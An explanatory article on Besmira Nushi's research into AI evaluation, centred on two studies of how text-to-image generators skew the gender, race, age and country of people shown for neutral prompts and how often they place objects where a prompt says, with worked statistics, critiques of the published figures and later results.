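# Besmira Nushi's studies of social bias and spatial errors in text-to-image models

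## What did Besmira Nushi and her colleagues test, and why?

Text-to-image models, also called image generators, produce a picture from a written description called a prompt. Besmira Nushi is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems fail and how to measure those failures. In 2022 and 2023, while she worked at Microsoft Research, she co-wrote two studies of image generators. One examines who appears in the images when a prompt, such as "a portrait of a doctor", doesn't specify gender, race, age or country. The other tests whether the models put objects in the positions the prompt describes, such as a cat to the left of a dog.

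Nushi led neither study. Naik (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, measured the depiction of people, with Nushi as the only co-author. Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, measured the placement of objects. Nushi is third of the eight authors on that paper, who come from Microsoft Research and two American universities. (It also circulates under an earlier title, *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation*.)

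Nushi studied in Tirana, Aachen and Trento and completed a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2016 before she joined Microsoft. Her Microsoft Research profile lists her interests as collaboration between people and AI and the "debugging and failure analysis" of machine-learning systems. The debugging work produced open-source software, including Error Analysis, a tool developers use to find and diagnose a trained model's failures. She moved to the chip maker NVIDIA in 2025. According to her speaker biography for an April 2026 PyTorch conference, she is a Senior AI Research Manager in Zurich and leads research on evaluating language models and AI agents. She still studies failures, and ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning research, lists her as a co-author of a 2026 paper on the "blind goal-directedness" of agents that operate computers.

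### How the models work

Image generators learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web. Both studies tested the leading generators of 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly released Stable Diffusion v1. Both generators are diffusion models. In training, the software adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. It then adjusts the network slightly to make the next estimate more accurate. After training on enough pictures, the network can start with pure noise and a prompt, and remove a little noise at a time until a picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce any number of images, and a single image is weak evidence about the model.

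Naik and Nushi describe DALL-E 2 as removing noise from the pixels, which takes a lot of memory, whereas Stable Diffusion removes it from a compressed numerical version of the picture and so runs on cheap graphics cards. They chose the two systems to represent both approaches. Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION, an open collection with billions of image-caption pairs in its largest version, while OpenAI did not give researchers access to DALL-E 2's training pictures. Far better generators have since replaced both systems, so every score from these studies describes the technology of 2022.

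A text-to-image model learns how to depict "left of" or a chief executive from regularities in its captioned training pictures, not from written rules. It uses the same regularities to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open. Naik and Nushi worried about a feedback loop. Earlier research had found skewed and harmful content in web collections and search results. A generator trained on them puts new pictures with the same skew back into circulation, and may undo corrections that others had already made. Gokhale and colleagues had a more practical motive. Directions and instructions are full of spatial language, and a model that ignores it is of little use to an illustrator who wants a particular layout.

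### From red teaming to measurement

The two papers grew out of a period when Microsoft could examine OpenAI's models before their wider release. *Frontiers of multimodal learning*, a Microsoft Research blog post from September 2023, describes this period. The Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics, had set up teams from across the company to look for risks in new models early. One such study, run jointly with OpenAI, examined text-to-image models. Engineers, researchers, security specialists and policy staff did red teaming, deliberately trying to make the models fail and noting where failures were common. They also looked at how products should present such models to users, made a first attempt at tools for measuring and reducing the problems, and considered how the technology might affect artists' rights and jobs.

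Red teaming can show that an image generator sometimes draws only men for a given job, but not how often, for which jobs, or whether a rival generator does better. According to Microsoft, the red-teaming findings prompted further work to quantify the failures more formally, "specifically as they relate to fairness-related harms". This description closely fits the bias study. The spatial study is more loosely connected, since Microsoft discusses it in the same post but as part of a different argument, about users' control over what a model produces.

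The post has no byline, so its opinions are Microsoft Research's rather than Nushi's. Her own are easier to find in her January 2024 talk, *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build many applications.) She says there that evaluation has become harder as models have become more general. Long, open-ended outputs are laborious to grade. New abilities often have no benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and where one exists, models may already score near the top of it or may have seen the questions in training. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Developers can also seldom tell from a score what to fix.

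Nushi has continued to work on benchmark questions that leak into training data. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025), which she wrote with four others, measures a language model's confidence in each text in a benchmark, then measures it again with another text from the same benchmark placed in front. The extra text usually raises confidence on unfamiliar material but often lowers it on memorised material, apparently because it disturbs recall. The contamination score is the share of texts on which confidence falls. Across 13 models with known training data, this score almost perfectly separated datasets the models had seen from datasets they had not, reaching 99.9% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%.

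She is blunter on social media, where she complained in April 2025 that the field keeps reporting results on tiny test sets without error bars (Nushi, 2025). Her example was two mathematics contests of about 30 questions each. The arithmetic supports her complaint. A model that gets half of such questions right in the long run has a standard error of about nine percentage points on any one set of 30, so a five-point lead over a competitor is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

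### Against the single score

All of this work shares the idea that a single overall score hides important failures. The clearest example, which Microsoft takes from a 2023 paper by Yu Yang, Nushi and two others, involves CLIP. This OpenAI model maps images and text into one numerical space, so that software can compute how similar a picture and a phrase are. CLIP recognised pacifiers 92.9% of the time when there was a baby in the photograph and 30.8% of the time when there was not. Many of its correct answers relied on the baby's face or the background. If nine in ten test photographs included a baby, average accuracy would be about 87%, which would hide how often CLIP misses pacifiers when there is no baby.

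An error like this is a systematic failure, meaning it recurs for an identifiable kind of input instead of occurring at random. Users can't avoid such a failure by trying again, but knowing the kind of input gives developers a place to start. To find these failures, Yang and colleagues used an object detector to tag what each image contained (baby, hand, can, pencil), then checked whether accuracy dropped when a given tag was present or absent. Microsoft recommends reporting the accuracy of the worst group next to the average.

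Nushi's remark about error bars also applies when results are broken down by kind of input. Each slice holds fewer examples than the whole, so its score is noisier, and someone who cuts the data in enough ways will find a bad slice by chance. Generating or collecting many examples for every slice addresses this, and it takes much less work with image generators than with photographs. Choosing the slices is harder, because a failure tied to a category nobody thought to tag stays hidden in the average.

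Researchers can also divide an evaluation by skill. In an earlier project on models that answer questions about photographs, Nushi and her coauthors paired hard questions with the easier ones they depend on. A model that correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows an emergency should also be able to find the fire engine. If it can't, its first answer was probably a guess. The spatial study applies the same method to image generators, checking whether both objects are present and, if so, whether they are arranged correctly.

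Image generators can be judged on the quality of their pictures and on what Microsoft calls controllability, the influence users have over getting exactly what they want. A picture can be photorealistic and still put a dog on the wrong side of a cat. In their paper, Gokhale, Nushi and their colleagues likewise argue that general-purpose scores are easy to run but cannot assess each skill a user cares about. They wanted their measure to supplement the older scores.

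By 2025, in the abstract of the conference talk *EUREKA*, Nushi, Balachandran and Vineet were calling for a better understanding of model failures and "whether they are consistent over time". That question applies to the two image studies because the models they tested are now obsolete, and it is still unclear which of the failures persist in newer models.

### What the usual scores miss

Two kinds of score dominated the comparison of image generators when these studies began. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features, and for each set one computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those lists. The distance is then

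FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means more alike. The first term grows if the generated pictures look different on average, the second if they vary too little or in the wrong ways. The prompt appears nowhere in the formula. If someone mirrored every generated picture, each "left" would become a "right" and the FID would hardly move.

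CLIPScore does use the prompt. It is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, so a picture and a fitting caption score high. CLIP learned to produce those vectors by matching web images with their own captions rather than those of other images. Detecting a cat and a dog in a picture is mostly enough to distinguish it from millions of unrelated pictures, so which animal is on the left rarely affects the match.

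Gokhale and colleagues devised a simple check of whether this matters. Take an image made for "a cat to the left of a dog" and score it against that caption. Then reverse the relation, so that the caption reads "a cat to the right of a dog", and score the same image again. The quantity of interest is the average difference over their whole set of 25,280 prompts:

Δs = average of [score(image, caption) − score(image, reversed caption)].

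For DALL-E 2, CLIPScore averaged 0.84, and reversing the caption changed it by 0.0018, about a fifth of one percent. For Stable Diffusion, the figures were 0.79 and 0.0015. For one of the other generators, the reversed caption scored slightly higher. The team also tried scores in which one program writes a caption for the generated image and another compares its wording with the original prompt. These did no better. The simplest of them, which counts shared single words, did not change for any model, probably because the captioning program almost never wrote "left" or "above".

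However, a good metric's score should drop in this test only if the images mostly match the original caption. If a generator placed its objects at random, half the pictures with both objects would fit the reversed caption, and even a perfect metric would show an average difference of zero. Readers therefore need to know how large a drop to expect. Gokhale and colleagues compare the drop with VISOR, their own measure, which counts an image as correct only if a detector finds both objects in the stated arrangement. For DALL-E 2, they report a VISOR of 0.38 and a drop of 0.55. That can't be right under their own formula, because a score that starts at 0.38 and cannot go below zero can fall by at most 0.38.

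Their other figures allow a repair. The detector found both objects in 64% of DALL-E 2's images, and the stated relation in 38%. The remaining 26% have both objects the wrong way round and so fit the reversed caption, which puts the true drop at about 0.12. That is much less than the published number, but it is still nearly a third of the score, against a fifth of a percent for CLIPScore, and the conclusion stands. (A stricter version of the test would use only images that people had checked, and count how often CLIP prefers the correct caption.)

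The flip test has no equivalent for measuring who appears in the pictures, because there is no wrong caption to test. "A portrait of a doctor" describes a woman as accurately as a man, so a thousand pictures can all match the caption even if none of them shows a woman. This failure is visible only across many images, so detecting it requires counting the people in them.

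## Whom do image generators show when the prompt does not say?

Naik and Nushi gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion neutral prompts, which don't specify gender, race, age or country, and counted who appeared in the pictures. Some prompts asked only for a "person". Others named an occupation ("a roofer"), one of 63 personality traits ("an energetic person") or an everyday situation, such as a wedding or a library. They wanted to measure representational bias, the over- or underrepresentation of groups of people or places across many generated images. They also tested whether expanded prompts, which add the missing descriptor, reduce this bias.

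For each neutral prompt about people, Naik and Nushi kept the first 50 images in which software detected a human. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image for gender, race and age after studying 37 labelled examples. Naik and Nushi used the majority label and dropped any image on which all three workers disagreed. As an automated check, they ran FairFace, a classifier trained on about 108,000 photographs balanced across seven racial groups: white, black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The workers used the same seven groups, along with four age bands and two genders.

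These labels record how a generated figure looks to a viewer, since the figure has no actual ancestry or gender identity. Still, as Naik and Nushi acknowledge, the binary gender labels leave out non-binary people, and the seven race labels divide continuous variation into separate categories.

The study excluded some occupations because their pictures rarely contained a usable face. "A garbage collector" tended to produce garbage containers, and photographers' cameras hid their faces. The main results cover 43 occupations, although the paper elsewhere gives 42 or 44. The prompts began with "a portrait of" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion, because those openings gave the clearest faces. That's sensible for image quality, but it means the two generators always received slightly different prompts.

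### People, jobs and traits

For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's images showed men and 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women, but at least 70% of the people in both sets were white. None of DALL-E 2's people looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, and 76% looked between 18 and 40. Stable Diffusion covered a wider range of ages but showed nobody who looked Latino or Middle Eastern.

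Occupations have an obvious reference distribution, a set of shares to compare the images with. Naik and Nushi used 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation images against US labour statistics | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations within 5 points of women's actual share | 8 of 43 | 7 of 43 |
| Correlation across occupations, share of women | 0.84 | 0.87 |
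| Correlation across occupations, share of white people | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Correlation across occupations, share of black people | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Occupations in which no black person appeared | 72% | 37% |

The two rows on women are consistent, even though a correlation of 0.84 is high and 8 out of 43 is poor, because correlation only measures whether the images have more women where the workforce has more women. Suppose five occupations are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% female, and a generator draws them as 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100% female. The generator keeps the order but exaggerates the imbalance in four of the five occupations, so the correlation is 0.98 but only one share is within five points of the real one.

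Many of the errors Naik and Nushi found followed gender stereotypes. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. Stable Diffusion also erred against stereotype, showing too many women as pilots and police officers.

For race, the images barely follow even the order of the statistics. White people fell short of their workforce share by more than 50% in DALL-E 2's images of nurses, announcers, housekeepers and childcare workers, so "the default is white" describes the images for "person" better than those for jobs. Part of this shortfall probably arises because the Bureau counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so most Latino workers also count as white, whereas Naik and Nushi treated Latino as a separate race. An accurate set of housekeeper images would therefore seem to show too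 few white people. The absence of black people is harder to explain this way.

Age followed the job too. At least 96% of DALL-E 2's receptionists, nurses and electricians looked between 18 and 40, while at least 78% of its chief executives looked between 40 and 60. (The age results also mention truck drivers and tax collectors, which Naik and Nushi give elsewhere as examples of excluded prompts.)

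Naik and Nushi tested personality traits only on DALL-E 2, because for some traits more than half of Stable Diffusion's pictures contained no human. Fourteen traits produced only men, among them "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive". Women were at least as common as men for just five: "sensitive", "affectionate", "harmonious", "supportive" and "warm". Naik and Nushi describe this as associating men with competence and women with warmth. That fits the female list better than the male one, which also includes "gullible", "boastful" and "dogmatic". A male majority for most traits would be expected, since DALL-E 2 drew men 70% of the time for "person", but the all-male traits go well beyond that. "Ambitious" and "determined" had the strongest association with black people, and "vigorous" and "detached" with East Asian people. Caring and altruistic traits more often produced people who looked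 over 60.

Image search engines had shown a milder form of the same skew. Naik and Nushi summarise a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, which found that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in the search results. In a follow-up using 2020 searches, Metaxa and colleagues found that women were still under-represented, as were people of colour. Naik and Nushi compared the generated images with those 2020 figures and concluded that the generators were in many ways a step back.

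### Which countries resemble the default?

People can't reliably tell which country a library is in from a picture, so Naik and Nushi measured geography indirectly. They generated 250 images for a prompt such as "a wedding" and 250 for "a wedding in Nigeria". They used CLIP to turn each image into a vector, averaged the vectors in each set, and computed the distance between the two averages. A small distance means the images generated without a country in the prompt resemble those generated for that country. They repeated this for 12 countries, the two most populous on each inhabited continent.

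When the prompt named no country, DALL-E 2's weddings looked much like its American ones (a distance of 0.02) and rather unlike its Nigerian ones (0.18). Across all situations, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were most often the farthest from the default in both generators. Germany was most often the closest for DALL-E 2, and the United States for Stable Diffusion.

The order reverses for some situations. DALL-E 2's default birthday party was closer to a Nigerian one (a distance of 0.05) than to an American one (0.08), and its default library was also closer to a Nigerian library (0.10) than to an American one (0.16). Stable Diffusion's birthday parties followed the usual pattern, with distances of 0.02 for the United States and 0.31 for Nigeria.

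These distances are easy to overinterpret because both averages come from generated pictures. The test compares a generator's default wedding pictures with its pictures of Nigerian weddings, not with photographs of real ones. Naik and Nushi show that both generators drew offices in Ethiopia as much poorer than the ones image search returned. A stereotype like that increases the distance even if the default office would look ordinary in Addis Ababa. The measure also doesn't show whether the difference is in the people, the clothes, the buildings or the light.

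A small distance is also ambiguous. In Stable Diffusion's pictures of gyms, every country was within 0.03 of the default. Gyms may look alike everywhere, or naming a country in the prompt may not have affected the pictures. If it never did, the generator would score close to zero for all 12 countries and look perfectly inclusive. The test therefore only weakly supports Naik and Nushi's conclusion that DALL-E 2 was generally more representative of the countries than Stable Diffusion. Measuring the distance between two batches made from the same prompt would also help, by showing how much distance arises by chance.

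### How much can 50 images show?

The paper's text gives no margins of error for the shares of people, but elementary probability can supply them. (The calculations below are not Naik and Nushi's.)

If a set of 50 images contains no women, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether an all-male set is evidence of bias therefore depends on the job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses figures of 31% for women's share of US chief executives and 4% for their share of construction labourers. A generator that matched the chief executives' share would almost never produce 50 men in a row, while one that matched the labourers' share would do so about 13% of the time.

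Even a generator that drew women exactly half the time would fail the five-point test for many occupations, because only about 52% of its samples of this size would land within five points of 50%. It should still pass for at least 22 of the 43 occupations. DALL-E 2 passed for eight and Stable Diffusion for seven, and chance can't plausibly explain results that low.

The absence of black workers is even less likely to be due to chance. If a generator showed black workers 12% of the time, roughly their share of the US labour force, a set of 50 images would include none about 0.2% of the time. Their share is lower in some occupations, so chance could leave them out of a few sets, but not out of the sets for 72% of occupations.

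Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, mentions 500 generated images, but the paper reports 50. With 500, the margins of error would be about a third as wide. The paper's number is safer to use because the paper describes the procedure in detail.

### Biased compared with what?

Labour statistics are an imperfect standard for judging image generators. They cover the United States, while a generator's users may be anywhere, and they reflect unequal access to jobs. Naik and Nushi accept both points. They write that matching the statistics would not make a generator fair and would only indicate that it doesn't worsen existing inequality.

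Whether a generator has improved can depend on the choice of reference. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Measured against an even split of men and women, the average imbalance was nearly the same in version 1.5 (28.9 points) and version 3 Medium (29.1 points). When the same images were measured against US labour statistics, the average shortfall of women shrank from 27.1 to 20.4 points. The newer version is therefore closer to mirroring the workforce, but no closer to ending the association of jobs with a gender. Some prompts have no clear reference. American "cleaners" are about 29% female if the word means janitors and 89% if it means maids and housekeepers.

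For occupations, Naik and Nushi found that the classifier FairFace agreed closely with the human workers on gender (correlations of 1 and 0.99) and on the share of black people (0.99 and 0.98), but less so on white people (0.87 and 0.89). They could not compute a meaningful figure for children, people over 60 or the other five racial groups, because the generators drew so few of them. FairFace may therefore be poor at recognising the people whose absence matters most. Such errors would have little effect on the neutral-prompt results for occupations and traits, which rest on the human labels, but would matter more for expanded prompts, which only FairFace labelled. The agreement is also slightly weaker evidence of FairFace's accuracy than it looks, because the workers' 37 practice examples came from the FairFace dataset.

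The most interesting dispute is over whether generators exaggerate at all. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its own training pictures instead of the workforce. They defined amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation. If engineers are 25% female in training and 10% female in the output, A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Averaged over 62 occupations and four prompts, it came to 12.57 points.

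But training captions differ from test prompts. More than half of them mention gender, and they do so most often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics included a gender word, against 30% for male mechanics. Captions that say only "mechanic", as the test prompt does, therefore accompany a higher share of pictures of men than mechanic captions do overall. When Seshadri and colleagues left out captions with gender words and chose those most similar to the prompts, amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points, partly because many of those captions state the gender outright. Among captions that don't, it was 2.05 points.

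So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced what it had learned for sentences of that kind. This doesn't refute Naik and Nushi, whose baseline was the workforce, and Seshadri and colleagues note that comparing against each baseline answers a different question. Someone who types "a mechanic" gets the same pictures whatever the explanation, but much of the apparent exaggeration comes from how people write captions on the web. Prompt wording may also account for some of the contrast between Naik and Nushi's two generators, since they used different openings for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In Seshadri and colleagues' results, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women.

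### Neutral prompts in newer generators

Neutral prompts still produce lopsided results, but the direction now varies more from one generator to the next. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 images with two commercial systems available in January 2026, using the near-synonyms "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. With 1,600 images from each system, sampling error is negligible. GPT Image 1.5 drew 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone", so any single figure for "the default person" is rather arbitrary.

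DeepFace, an automated classifier, labelled about 96% of the people in each set as white. The share was at least 70% for the 2022 generators, so the skew appears to have worsened, though the studies labelled their images differently. Balestri's separate measurements of skin colour give some reason to doubt DeepFace's labels, because many of the people Gemini generated had medium skin tones. Makeup and warm lighting may explain some of this, but DeepFace may also be too quick to label people white. The 2026 figure is evidence of a strong skew, but its exact size is uncertain.

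For occupations, Gupta and Brown found no steady progress across Stable Diffusion versions. Men made up 77% of the images in version 1.5, 81% in SDXL and 70% in version 3 Medium, while the share of white people rose from 57% to 62%. Their numbers also come from DeepFace, and one of the two researchers checked only 50 images by hand. They report that 35% of version 1.5's nurses were men, whereas Naik and Nushi's human labellers saw almost no men among version 1's nurses. Different prompts may explain the gap, but DeepFace may also have misclassified women as men, which would inflate every male share in the study.

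Midjourney, another commercial generator, still seems to rank jobs by their share of women roughly correctly. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), it drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt was just the occupation's name. Eight of those 11 have a published figure in US statistics, and women are the majority in seven of the eight.

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 skewed in the opposite direction from its predecessor. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that it drew mostly Asian people for neutral occupation prompts, and mostly women in several roles, while xAI's Grok-2 often drew mostly white people. *BAFIS* (2026) reports an even gender split for DALL-E 3, though an even total can still consist of female nurses and male surgeons. *BAFIS* also compares English and German prompts and reports more gender skew in English and more ethnic skew in German, so an audit in one language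 may not hold for another.

The skew can also depend on how many people are in the picture. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) gave 25 prompts from software-engineering courses to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, and had two people label all 500 images. Pictures of groups were generally diverse, but pictures of one person showed mostly light-skinned men. Some male majority is unsurprising, since men are about 74% of US computer-science bachelor's students. The difference between group and individual pictures matters more, because someone who checked only the group pictures would miss the skew.

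## Do image generators put objects where the prompt says?

In 2022, image generators usually did not place objects where the prompt said. DALL-E 2, the best generator Gokhale and colleagues tested, drew both objects in the requested arrangement in 38% of its images. The best generators of 2026 get simple two-object prompts right about nine times in ten, but they do much worse when a prompt describes a crowded scene or uses an object's own left and right rather than the viewer's.

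### From a prompt to a score

The test prompts form a set called SR2D. To build it, Gokhale and colleagues took the 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, which make 3,160 possible pairs. They wrote eight prompts for each pair, combining four relations (left, right, above, below) with two orders of naming the objects. "A cat to the left of a dog" is one, and "a dog to the right of a cat", which describes the same layout, is another. That makes 25,280 prompts, and at four images per prompt each generator produced 101,120 images. (Some papers give 31,680 prompts. As *InfSplign* (2025) explains, the released dataset also contains 6,320 prompts that only join two objects with "and".)

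Software then scores each image. An object detector called OWL-ViT looks for the two objects and draws a box around each one it finds. Next, the software compares the centres of the boxes. Object A counts as being to the left of object B if its centre is further left, even by one pixel, and the rule for above and below works the same way. Finally, the software checks this result against the prompt.

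Object accuracy is the share of images in which the detector finds both objects. VISOR, short for "verifying spatial object relationships", is the share of images that contain both objects in the stated relation. Conditional VISOR is the share of correct relations among only those images that contain both objects. It follows that

VISOR = object accuracy × conditional VISOR.

VISOR-n is the share of prompts for which at least n of the four images are correct. VISOR-1 matters to an illustrator who will pick the best of four pictures, and VISOR-4 to someone who needs the right layout every time.

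Gokhale and colleagues illustrate the measures with 16 images made from four prompts, such as "an orange above a giraffe". Five images are correct, six contain both objects in the wrong arrangement, and five lack an object. Object accuracy is therefore 11/16, or 68.75%, VISOR is 5/16, or 31.25%, and conditional VISOR is 5/11, or 45.45%. One prompt has three correct images, another has two, and the remaining prompts have none. So VISOR-1 and VISOR-2 are both 50%, VISOR-3 is 25% and VISOR-4 is zero. The average of these four numbers always equals VISOR, here 31.25%, so it can be used to check published tables.

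### The 2022 results

| Generator | Object accuracy | Conditional VISOR | VISOR | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 63.93% | 59.27% | 37.89% | 73.59% | 7.49% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.83% | 63.24% | 30.25% | 64.42% | 4.70% |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 29.86% | 62.98% | 18.81% | 46.60% | 1.63% |
| CogView2 | 18.47% | 65.89% | 12.17% | 33.47% | 0.57% |

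(The paper's text gives 8.54% for DALL-E 2's last figure. The averaging rule shows that the table is right, because only 7.49% is consistent with a VISOR of 37.89%.)

DALL-E 2 ranked first because it was much better at drawing both objects. When both were present, it arranged them correctly less often than the other models did. CogView2 arranged them correctly most often, but that result covers only the 18% of its images that contained both objects, and those images may well show the easier pairs.

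Conditional VISOR scores should be compared with a chance level of about 50%. A generator that ignored words like "left" would score about that much however it usually arranged objects, because the centre rule compares a single coordinate and SR2D contains the opposite of every relation. For example, if it always put the first-named object on the left, it would pass every "left" prompt and fail every "right" prompt.

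If a generator follows the stated relation in a fraction f of the images with both objects and places the objects at random in the rest, its conditional VISOR will be f + (1 − f)/2. On this reading, which isn't in the paper, DALL-E 2's 59% means it followed the relation in about 19% of those images, compared with 26% for Stable Diffusion v1 and 32% for CogView2. With tens of thousands of images, DALL-E 2's nine-point margin over chance can't be luck, but it is small.

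DALL-E 2's failures cluster by prompt, a pattern that appears in the last two columns of the table but that the paper doesn't discuss. If every image had an independent 37.89% chance of being correct, 85% of prompts would have at least one correct image and 2% would have all four correct. The real figures are 74% and 7%. A user who has just received four wrong pictures is therefore less likely than average to get a right one on the fifth try.

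Part of the reason must be that some pairs are harder to draw than others, but that can't be all of it. If each image containing both objects had an independent 59% chance of arranging them correctly, no prompt could do better than 59% per image, and prompts with four correct images could be at most 36% as common as prompts with exactly three. For DALL-E 2 they are 47% as common (7.49% of prompts against 15.77%), so correct arrangements cluster by prompt too. This could happen if a generator arranges a pair the same way regardless of the prompt. For example, if it always draws an airplane above a donut, it will get "an airplane above a donut" right every time and "a donut above an airplane" wrong every time.

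### Which prompts fail

All the generators drew single objects much more reliably than pairs. They were less likely to draw both animals when the prompt specified a spatial relation, as in "an elephant to the right of a cat", than when it said only "an elephant and a cat". When only one object appeared, it was usually the one the prompt named first. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

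Gokhale and colleagues counted how often each pair of objects appears together in the MS-COCO photographs. For every generator, the more common pairs had higher object accuracy and higher conditional VISOR. DALL-E 2 did best on pairs such as an animal and an outdoor object, and poorly on pairs such as a vehicle and a kitchen appliance. This is a problem for illustrators, who may want a generator for scenes that nobody has photographed.

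Sometimes the generators merged the two objects into one, for instance by turning an animal into a pattern on an object. In a study with human raters, 32% of DALL-E 2's images had merged objects, the highest share of the four generators tested.

In a smaller experiment with Stable Diffusion, the team added size and colour words to the prompts in 15 combinations, and scores fell in 13 of them. Colour words lowered scores the most, while size words sometimes raised them.

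Equivalent prompts often produced different layouts. DALL-E 2 gave the same arrangement for pairs like "a cat above a dog" and "a dog below a cat" only 48% of the time. Two unrelated images, each with a 59% chance of being right, would agree about 52% of the time, so DALL-E 2's layouts were no more consistent than chance. CogView2's layouts matched 66% of the time, compared with the 55% expected by chance.

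### How far to trust the detector

All these scores depend on software that finds objects in pictures, and it might misread strange generated ones. To check the software, Gokhale and colleagues collected 1,000 images from each of four generators and had three Mechanical Turk workers examine each image. The workers' answers ranked the generators in the same order as VISOR did. On individual images, the workers and the software agreed between 73% and 89% of the time, depending on the generator and the measure.

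The higher agreement figures overstate how well VISOR matches human judgement. The software accepted only 12% of CogView2's images as correct. If people accepted about as many, a program that rejected every image would agree with them 88% of the time, and VISOR's agreement for CogView2 was 88.48%. DALL-E 2 is a better test because its successes and failures are more evenly balanced, and VISOR's agreement there was 77%. Some of the disagreement arises because the images are hard to judge. All three workers gave the same answer about the spatial relation for only 48% of DALL-E 2's images and 23% of CogView2's. Merged objects are especially hard to score because their centres nearly coincide, so a difference of a few pixels can change the result.

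A second detector gave very different numbers. With DETR, which learned from the MS-COCO photographs, DALL-E 2's object accuracy fell from 63.93% to 14.80%, and Stable Diffusion v1's from 29.86% to 14.17%. The paper states that both detectors rank the generators identically, but its own figures contradict this. Under DETR, Stable Diffusion has a VISOR of 8.09% and DALL-E 2 has 7.98%, which is effectively a tie. (The error is easy to miss because the table's headings for VISOR and conditional VISOR are swapped. The averaging rule shows which is which.)

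The paper's flip-test figures for VISOR are wrong for all eight generators in that test, not just DALL-E 2. Each published drop is larger than the generator's VISOR score. For Stable Diffusion v1, the main results imply a drop of about 0.08 instead of the published 0.23.

DALL-E 2's large lead in object accuracy therefore depends on the detector, although the human ratings support ranking it first. The finding about arrangement depends less on the detector. In the DETR results, dividing VISOR by object accuracy gives a conditional VISOR of 54% for DALL-E 2 and 57% for Stable Diffusion, so these generators were not far above chance under either detector.

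### Two objects in newer generators

Few developers now report VISOR scores for their newest generators. A more common test is GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts from 2023 that includes a position category. GenEval also uses a detector, but it requires a clear gap between the objects, so its scores are not comparable with VISOR scores.

According to *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a technical report on the generator of the same name, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.89 for drawing two objects but only 0.34 for position. Generators had the same weakness in 2022. Others have since largely closed the gap. GPT Image 1 scores 0.92 for two objects and 0.75 for position, and Nucleus-Image scores 0.95 and 0.85.

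Even these position scores are probably too low. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected over 23,000 human judgements of images made from GenEval's prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the automatic score (44.8%) nearly matched the human score (42.5%). For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score was 75.4% and the human score 93.1%. These totals cover all of GenEval's categories. In the position category, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table tends to fail because the objects' bounding boxes overlap. *EPIC* (2026) describes a similar check on a newer system, in which GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 correct. Because the check covered only rejected images, it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

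*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent equivalent to SR2D. Its simplest prompts ask for one object placed relative to another. As with VISOR, an image with a missing object counts as wrong. The prompts also state which way one object faces and include "in front of" and "behind", which are scored by software that estimates depth. The figures below cover only placement.

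| Generator | Correct placement, described from the viewer's side | Correct placement, described from the object's side |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 | 94.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 90.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT Image 1 | 88.4% | 47.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 87.7% | 60.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The first column is the one to compare with DALL-E 2's VISOR score of 38%. The prompts and scoring differ, but not enough to explain a 50-point gap. Progress has been uneven, though. FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024, scores only 50%.

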